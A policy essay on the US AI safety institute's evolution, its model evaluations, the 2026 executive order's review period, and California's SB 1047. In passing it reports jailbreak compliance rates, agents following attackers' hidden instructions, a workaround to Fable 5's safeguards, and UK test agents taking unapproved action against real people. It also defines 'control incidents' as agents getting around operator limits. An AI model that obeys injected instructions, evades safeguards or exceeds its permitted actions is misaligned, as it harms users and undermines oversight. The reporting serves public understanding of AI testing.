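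The institute's outside partnerships changed little. AISI's consortium had more than 280 member organisations in December 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and NIST counted more than 290 in March 2026. Research agreements with groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio give CAISI access to private benchmarks, which are useful because developers can't have trained their models on unpublished questions. NIST has since re-formed the consortium around innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

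CAISI has written more guidance than AISI did. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft about how to run and report automated tests. Later papers covered the statistics of test results and the monitoring of models after release. In November 2026, NIST opened another draft for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and the comment period runs until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone, such as an amateur attempting laboratory biology. It is close to the "marginal risk" in AISI's second draft on misuse.

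The range of risks has also widened again. In October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems that summer, CAISI joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's limits. It advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently, and to build ways to shut them down quickly. Lutnick's three examples of demonstrable risks in June 2025 did not include loss of control, presumably because it seemed speculative then.

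### Security flaws and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of CAISI's work with American developers is confidential, but the companies have described some of it. In 2025 CAISI tested OpenAI's agent products, including ChatGPT Agent, for flaws that could endanger the system or its users. According to OpenAI's account, reposted on brainai-pro.pages.dev as *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work combined traditional cybersecurity testing with red-teaming aimed at AI and led to concrete improvements in the product.

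The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, on safeguards against biological misuse. It reports that its red-teaming with them revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests.

These results support the argument that companies will show a tester things they might hide from a regulator. A company has good reason to let skilled outsiders find a security flaw before criminals do, and fixing one rarely requires it to delay or abandon a product. A harder test of these agreements would be a problem that the company can't easily fix, such as a dangerous ability that customers are paying for. We can't tell from OpenAI's account what a company would do then.

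### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known public report, released on 30 September 2025, is about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version of R1, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

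Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* sums up the conclusion as underperformance in areas including accuracy, security and cost. The main figures in the evaluation were:

- When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models.
- Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.
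- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result is probably the most useful of these. A business that connects a model to its email needs to know how easily a stranger can take over the model, and a twelvefold gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

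The jailbreak result matters less than it seems to, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards altogether, as CAISI acknowledged in a later assessment. The difference between 94% and 8% would hardly matter to a determined criminal. It matters more for products that companies build on DeepSeek and offer to the public, because their users can't alter the model. The cost result depends on which American model CAISI picked and when it made the comparison, since prices in this industry change every few months.

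One can also object to the purpose of the exercise. Lutnick used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and CAISI's mandate includes promoting American AI. It would be unfair to conclude that the testers skewed their numbers, and the largest gaps would be hard to explain by skewing alone. But an agency with this mandate should expect foreign readers to discount its comparisons, however careful it is. CAISI could address this by publishing equally detailed reports on the weaknesses of American models.

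CAISI went on to assess other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world at the time. Overall it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and at hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

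The assessment puts models on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it would have odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance, and a model 200 points above it would have about a 76% chance. This scale lets CAISI compare models over time even after the older tests become too easy.

These evaluations didn't require the cooperation that AISI had to negotiate with American companies, because anyone can download an open model. The evaluations show that CAISI has kept its technical skill, but they are weak evidence that testing by agreement works.

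### The agreements of May 2026

Better evidence came on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate models before and after release. NIST added that it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI therefore had agreements with five leading developers, up from two under AISI. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord that September, were not among the five.

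NIST's March slides show more of what such an agreement contains than AISI's announcements did. The developer gives CAISI privileged access to its models, and the two sides share results in confidence to improve safeguards and testing methods. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid CAISI from trying to jailbreak the model or probe it for security flaws.

The May agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although Lutnick's mandate had mentioned only unclassified tests. This should improve the tests, because someone who knows how nuclear weapons work can judge a model's answers without revealing secrets to the company's staff, but the public will never see some of the results.

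CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by then isn't comparable to the two joint tests that AISI had published by the end of 2024, because AISI may have run tests that it never published. NIST did not say how many of CAISI's evaluations took place before a model's release, how long each lasted, or whether any company changed or delayed a model as a result. If CAISI had run 40 evaluations in the eleven months after its renaming and spent its entire budget on them, it would have had about $230,000 for each. Some may have been quick checks with automated benchmarks.

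The industry approved of the arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right home in government for this work and for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* argued that combining government expertise with the company's experience of running AI systems would help both sides manage risks to national security and public safety. Companies evidently find the arrangement useful, but it also requires little of them, and having a friendly testing body gives them a convenient argument against a compulsory one. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering an order on oversight of new models. The first agreements had similarly come while California was preparing to vote on an AI bill.

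### Three heads in four months

The centre's leadership was unstable throughout this period. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and then changed its mind. Axios says officials reportedly pushed him out after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead describes a change of plan, and a correction to the article withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI altogether.

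Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That makes a resignation in protest seem less likely, although a department would also say this about an awkward departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his other job. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

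Unstable leadership is a particular problem for CAISI because it relies on companies' agreement. A regulator can use its legal powers while it waits for a new director, but CAISI has to persuade companies to give it early access to their models, enough time to test them, and versions without safeguards. A company's lawyers will be more cautious about agreeing to this if they don't know who will be in charge when the results come in.

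### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. That order gave the NSA a leading role in classifying models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

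Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He urged them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that this would help the developers of American models and benchmarks. The letter also credits CAISI with a leading role in showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, an argument for openness that a White House worried about China might accept.

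The halt was not complete. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, less than three weeks after Budd's letter. It then published a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Moonshot was still preparing to release the model for download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model's hacking abilities trailed those of the leading American models. The pause may never have covered Chinese models, or officials may have relaxed it after the letter. CAISI has since published guidance, but the Kimi study is the latest model assessment in NIST's news list.

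There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat the attack, and a company that fears embarrassing publicity may offer less access next time. These risks justify leaving out details or delaying publication, as AISI did in 2024 when it published results only after the models were on sale, but they are a poor reason to publish nothing about American models.

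Publication also lets outsiders catch testers' mistakes. AISI's 2024 joint report on o1 gave two different scores for the same hacking test, and outsiders could notice the discrepancy only because the report was public. If CAISI makes a similar mistake in a confidential report, the only people likely to catch it are the company, which may prefer the mistaken result, and officials who may not have time to check.

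### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who knew about the discussions and remained anonymous to protect current staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the report, adds that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

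The centre had by then changed its name again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new term for AI. Its mandate barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small changes in how it refers to other parts of NIST.

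Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A White House official who reads a worrying result can call a chief executive that afternoon, while a NIST scientist can only write a recommendation. But the same official may want a particular company's model on sale for political reasons, and would see the result before anyone outside government could ask about it.

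The institute's independence was limited even before it was renamed. AISI was part of a department whose head served at the president's pleasure, so Biden could have told it what to publish, just as Trump's officials reportedly did. Its independence rested on habit and on NIST's long reputation for staying out of politics. That reputation still has some value, but an informal line to the White House bypasses the NIST managers who would normally protect it.

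### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also works with companies by agreement, and Microsoft has arrangements with both bodies. According to the Associated Press, CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which would make the British figure about $80 million. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that the UK institute employs former OpenAI and Google staff and has become a model for other countries.

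UK AISI also publishes a good deal about American models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments took an interest, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute published an incident report about its own testing after its AI agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test.

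The British institute's practice of publishing its findings weakens the argument that CAISI must keep its own secret to get access to companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with the British institute, which publishes unwelcome findings about their products, so they would probably tolerate the same from CAISI. The American government has some additional reasons for caution because its testers draw on classified knowledge of weapons. That can justify keeping a test of a model's nuclear knowledge secret, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold a hacking test like the British one on Claude Mythos.

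For now, the only government assessment Americans can read of how well that model can hack is the British one. Funding is part of the reason, but the British government's willingness to let its testers speak publicly matters at least as much. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### Continuity or decline

People disagreed about the renaming from the start. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned to put AISI into law, welcomed what it called the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School a month after the announcement, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Stanciuc (2026) likewise called the change "more than cosmetic"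 in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

The optimists were mostly right about the first year. Anyone who predicted in February 2025 that the Trump administration would abandon testing was wrong. Axios had reported that CAISI would probably shift from safety to acceleration, but later found that it was still testing models. CAISI kept its taskforce, methods and agreements, and added three developers.

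Carvao's point about public accountability looks stronger after the second year. CAISI published freely for a year under its new name, so the renaming did not cause the loss of openness. CAISI became less open when models became dangerous enough for the White House to take a close interest in them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) argued that cuts to federal agencies, contradictory views on regulation, and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Confidential testing makes that distrust hard to answer, because outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI is doing good work.

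Access has survived without a statute, probably because both sides benefit from it. Independence and openness have done worse, since companies have no strong reason to insist on either and officials can remove them with an instruction. A statute could protect them by giving the director a fixed term, requiring CAISI to publish at least a summary of each evaluation within a set time, and limiting who may edit it. A law that only made the centre permanent would protect its name and perhaps its budget, but the White House could still ask to see the results first.

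## Whether a government review period amounts to a power to block release

CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees, and it can't block a release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another route to early access and gave the security agencies the leading role. This route is also formally voluntary. But ten days after the signing, an export control directive forced two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks after that, OpenAI was sending officials the names of customers for its newest model. Critics say that the United States now licenses frontier AI without a licensing law, which the administration denies. The dispute is partly about terminology, but for a company with a finished model, the practical question is what happens if it refuses officials' request to delay release.

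### From Mythos to the signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release and gave access to only a handful of organisations. The Trump administration had ended the reporting duty Biden had imposed on its first day in office, so apart from CAISI's agreements it had no settled way of examining such a model before release.

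By early May, officials were planning an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that a working group of executives and officials would design the oversight, with a formal government review among the options. Such a review could have meant preclearance, but the administration was divided, and some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. The White House cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Testing would then have been a condition of selling to governments, which is much weaker than a condition of release, though few large AI companies would willingly lose those customers.

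On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the planned order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, said that Trump might sign it as soon as 21 May. The White House called off the signing that day, and the order came 12 days later. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be.

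The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, but the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials the agencies must consult.

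Sixty days is a long time in the AI industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 56 days later. A 90-day review that started on the day of GPT-5.6's release would still have been running when Astra's release began.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the new arrangement, in consultation with several other offices. In the White House text it works like this:

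1. The agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask for a ruling while the model is still in development.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
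4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company hands over a model on 1 March and the government uses the whole period, trusted partners get the model on 31 March and the public gets it when the partner stage ends. The order puts no limit on that stage, so the public could wait for months under its terms. Officials who help choose the trusted partners also influence which customers get the model first.

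The section does not specify what happens if a model gets a bad result. It sets no pass mark, gives officials no right to extend the 30 days, and doesn't require the developer to fix anything. On this text alone, the government has an opportunity to examine a model but no power to block its release.

Section 3(c) then rules out a stronger reading. It provides that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize the creation of" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of models. This is narrower than a promise not to license AI, because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including export controls. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government. A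 company that felt coerced would therefore need some other legal ground for a lawsuit.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the administration's later conduct a "stark contradiction" of the order. That seems fair politically, since most readers would have taken 3(c) as reassurance. But it goes too far as a legal claim, because the Commerce Department used export control powers that the order had left alone.

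Ropes & Gray's lawyers warned in June of a different risk, that a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies because the criteria are classified. Classification also keeps outsiders from commenting on the criteria as they could on an ordinary federal standard. The lawyers added that voluntary frameworks tend to become harder to refuse once most of an industry has joined. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation, even though no rule has changed.

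### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed the framework in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not, so the White House is choosing to withhold it.

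Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed (the public can't download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". These criteria also look broader than the order, which refers only to hacking ability. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Staff from several agencies will share the review.

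During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thought this seemed to refer to the developer's own staff. If so, a company that volunteers would be unable to use its best model for much of its work for a month, including its own research. It is hard to see why a company would agree to that without a reward or a threat. But the order calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access, so the limit might instead apply to government employees. A one-page public clarification would settle which employees are meant.

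The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. Industry sources told Semafor that others may not join because they don't know what they would be joining (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The wish is understandable, since only a test shows which models pass the threshold, but it goes well beyond the order, which lets each developer decide whether to take part.

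The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

### How four releases went

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, on 9 June, together with Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users. In the preceding weeks it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. The directive to suspend access arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reason. According to the company, officials had only verbally described a way around the safeguards, which involved asking Fable to read a particular body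 of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any such workaround.

Anthropic let officials examine the safeguards before it launched the model, but still had to withdraw the model three days later. It had received neither a refusal before the launch nor an approval it could rely on afterwards, whereas a real licensing system would have given it one or the other.

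Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, which Axios called the first such request before a launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" ability and did not mention a failed test. The source said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's "critical" level for hacking, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

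OpenAI's accounts of how customers were selected differed. It wrote publicly that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, and told reporters that it sent names and received feedback. But Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026), which put the initial number of customers at 20. A company might well use the mildest wording in public, so the memo is probably the better guide to how the process felt inside OpenAI.

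On 21 July, Google said it had made a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release, and nobody reported a delay.

OpenAI then slowed its next model, Astra, on its own initiative. In early August its internal tests could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability, so it held back development until it had better safeguards, as its published policy required. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level. The government also reviewed Astra, and Altman called this a "productive process", according to AInauten, a news aggregator. The phased release began on 3 September.

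| Model | What officials did | What the company wanted | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals from using them | To keep both on the market | A possible way round Fable's safeguards | Offline from 12 June; full access back on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited first release | An open launch | "Mythos-like" ability | Limited preview on 26 June; general release 13 days later |
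| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Had access before release | No known disagreement | None | No reported delay |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before release | A slower release | OpenAI's own test results | Phased release from 3 September |

### Why critics call it licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps did, because officials decide which models are safe enough, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It notes that Axios reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. That wording suggests OpenAI was not free to launch the model without approval.

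The argument depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and Anthropic's case strongly hints at the answer. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Bove doesn't date the requests, but they probably came in the three days between Fable's release and the directive, since asking Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily would have made little sense once it was offline. So officials probably asked first, and used the export controls when Anthropic refused.

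A government that has issued one such directive may not have to issue another, because the risk of one can be enough to make a company wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model two weeks earlier is worth $100 million to a company, and that a directive like the one Anthropic received would cost it $1 billion. The company would do better to wait if it thought the chance of a directive was above 10%, and to an outsider it would seem to have chosen to cooperate. The cost of a sudden shutdown could be far higher for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that summer.

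Contracts add to the pressure. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra came out. The dispute shows that this administration will punish a supplier that turns it down, but it was about military use rather than testing, so it doesn't show that a company would lose contracts for refusing a review.

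Many of the critics think an unwritten licence is worse than a written one, and do not oppose regulation itself. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had attacked the reporting duty Biden imposed, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome". The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has evidence of anything like that, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out about it under the present arrangement.

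### Why defenders say there is no licence

No licensing rule applied to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could have launched it on 26 June without breaking any known law. The company called its decision voluntary. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy described the framework as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", which fairly describes its text.

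Companies also have their own reasons to go slowly. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April, before there was any order, and OpenAI held back Astra because of its own findings. Staggering the release of a model that is good at hacking gives defenders time to repair their systems and spares the developer some of the blame if something goes wrong. It is therefore impossible to tell from release dates alone whether a company was being cautious or feared government action. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

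The export controls are also a clumsier way to block a release than a licence. The June directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic shut them down for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since told AI companies to consider whether they need such checks (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A developer that built them could keep serving Americans under a similar directive. Losing its foreign customers and perhaps some of its best researchers would still be a serious loss, but the government would not have blocked the release at home.

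The framework also exempts open models. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. This is good evidence that officials did not set out to control every release, since it would be odd for a licensing authority to ignore every model that anyone can download, particularly when the best open models are often Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. The exemption does not cover the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are closed.

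The weakness in the defenders' case is that it relies on a freedom no company has visibly used. Officials can block a release without a legal veto if every developer with a powerful model does what they ask.

### What would tell the two apart

The review period would be working as preclearance if the NSA's tests produced bad results and the launch was delayed even though the company still wanted to go ahead. Nobody has publicly reported a case like this. Fable is the nearest, but the government acted after the launch, and it was responding to a reported way around the safeguards instead of a benchmark score. With Astra, the worrying results were OpenAI's own, and the company wanted the delay.

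GPT-5.6's limited release is in some ways stronger evidence of a power to block release than a delay after a failed test would be. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company therefore held back the model against its own preference because officials asked, although nobody had reported a bad result. After an alarming test, a company might agree to a delay simply because it was good advice, but that explanation is harder to believe here.

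Defenders of the arrangement would have a much stronger case if a company with a covered model declined the review, or launched on its own date after officials had asked for more time, and faced no consequences. No company is known to have done this. Meta came closest to holding out. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done. There is no report of a penalty, and by August Meta was at the meeting on the framework. This suggests that a company can stay out for a while, but it is little evidence of what would happen to one that refused a request over a particular dangerous model.

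Anthropic's resistance over Fable is the only known refusal of that sort, and if events happened in the likely order, the company lost more than two weeks of sales because of it. But the refusal may not have been the reason officials acted, since they said they were responding to a security risk and may have believed it. Others may have refused quietly without consequences, and outsiders would not know because the NSA hasn't named the participants.

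If the framework let a developer release its model after 30 days whatever the tests found, it would be only a review period. If the developer first had to satisfy officials, it would be preclearance, even if it were described as voluntary. The government has not published the criteria for covered models or the consequences of meeting them. When officials eased the export controls in late June and let some organisations have Mythos 5 again, it was also unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, has published its definition of critical hacking ability.

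On this evidence, the order itself gives the government no power to block a release. Other laws give it a partial power, and officials learn from the review when to use it. For a few weeks in June and July 2026, the combination worked much like licensing for the two companies with the strongest models. There is less evidence from the period since then. Astra's release is about as consistent with a cooperative review as with a permission system, and the companies may have learned to ask early enough that officials don't have to refuse them. Determined officials could probably still delay a closed model by some weeks. It is much less certain that they could keep one off the American market for a year, because a company facing losses on that scale would have good reason to go to court.

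Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A statute would also have to specify what happens after a bad test, which the order leaves open. Senator Warner's bill would make 45 days of early access compulsory, but a company that complied could still be unsure whether it was free to release its model when that period ended.

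## Why testing mandates met less opposition than licensing, and where they did not

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models. In August 2024 his company, OpenAI, opposed a California bill that required no licence and left developers to run their own tests. These positions don't fit easily with the usual view that compulsory testing met less opposition than licensing because it requires less of developers.

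Testing by agreement met less opposition than licensing, as is usually thought. It had the industry's support in Congress and survived a change of administration. The comparison is harder for tests required by law. Licensing drew sharp criticism from academics and open-model developers, but OpenAI and Microsoft supported it, and no licensing bill came close enough to passing for opponents to need a serious campaign. Companies also risked little by endorsing an outline of a licensing system, whereas California's testing bill, SB 1047, had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision.

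### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers had passed by 29 August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by training a covered model further, but only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Few universities or start-ups would have met either set of thresholds.

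The developer of such a model would have had to:

1. before training, protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure;
2. before release, assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and record the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them;
3. keep the model off the market, and out of most internal use, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm;
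4. report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and send a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release;
5. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report.

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. This exclusion is close to the idea of marginal risk in AISI's guidance on misuse.

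SB 1047 was therefore a testing mandate under which companies tested their own models. No official had to approve a release, but the attorney general could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, or issue an injunction. An injunction did not require harm or an imminent threat, so a judge could probably have stopped a release beforehand.

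The standard for liability may have worried companies more than the penalties did. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have compared its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If three developers ran a two-month biology test and a fourth ran a two-week one, the fourth would have had to explain the difference. The bill would also have required developers to keep records that could be used against them, such as test results showing a warning sign in a model they went on to release.

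### Who fought the bill, and why Newsom vetoed it

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the prospect of the bill's passage set off an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry, and that the bill would have set a de facto national standard. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. Lofgren did not object to testing in general, and a few weeks later she supported the House bill to write AISI into law, but she thought the science was too immature for a mandate.

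The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had all campaigned for it, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

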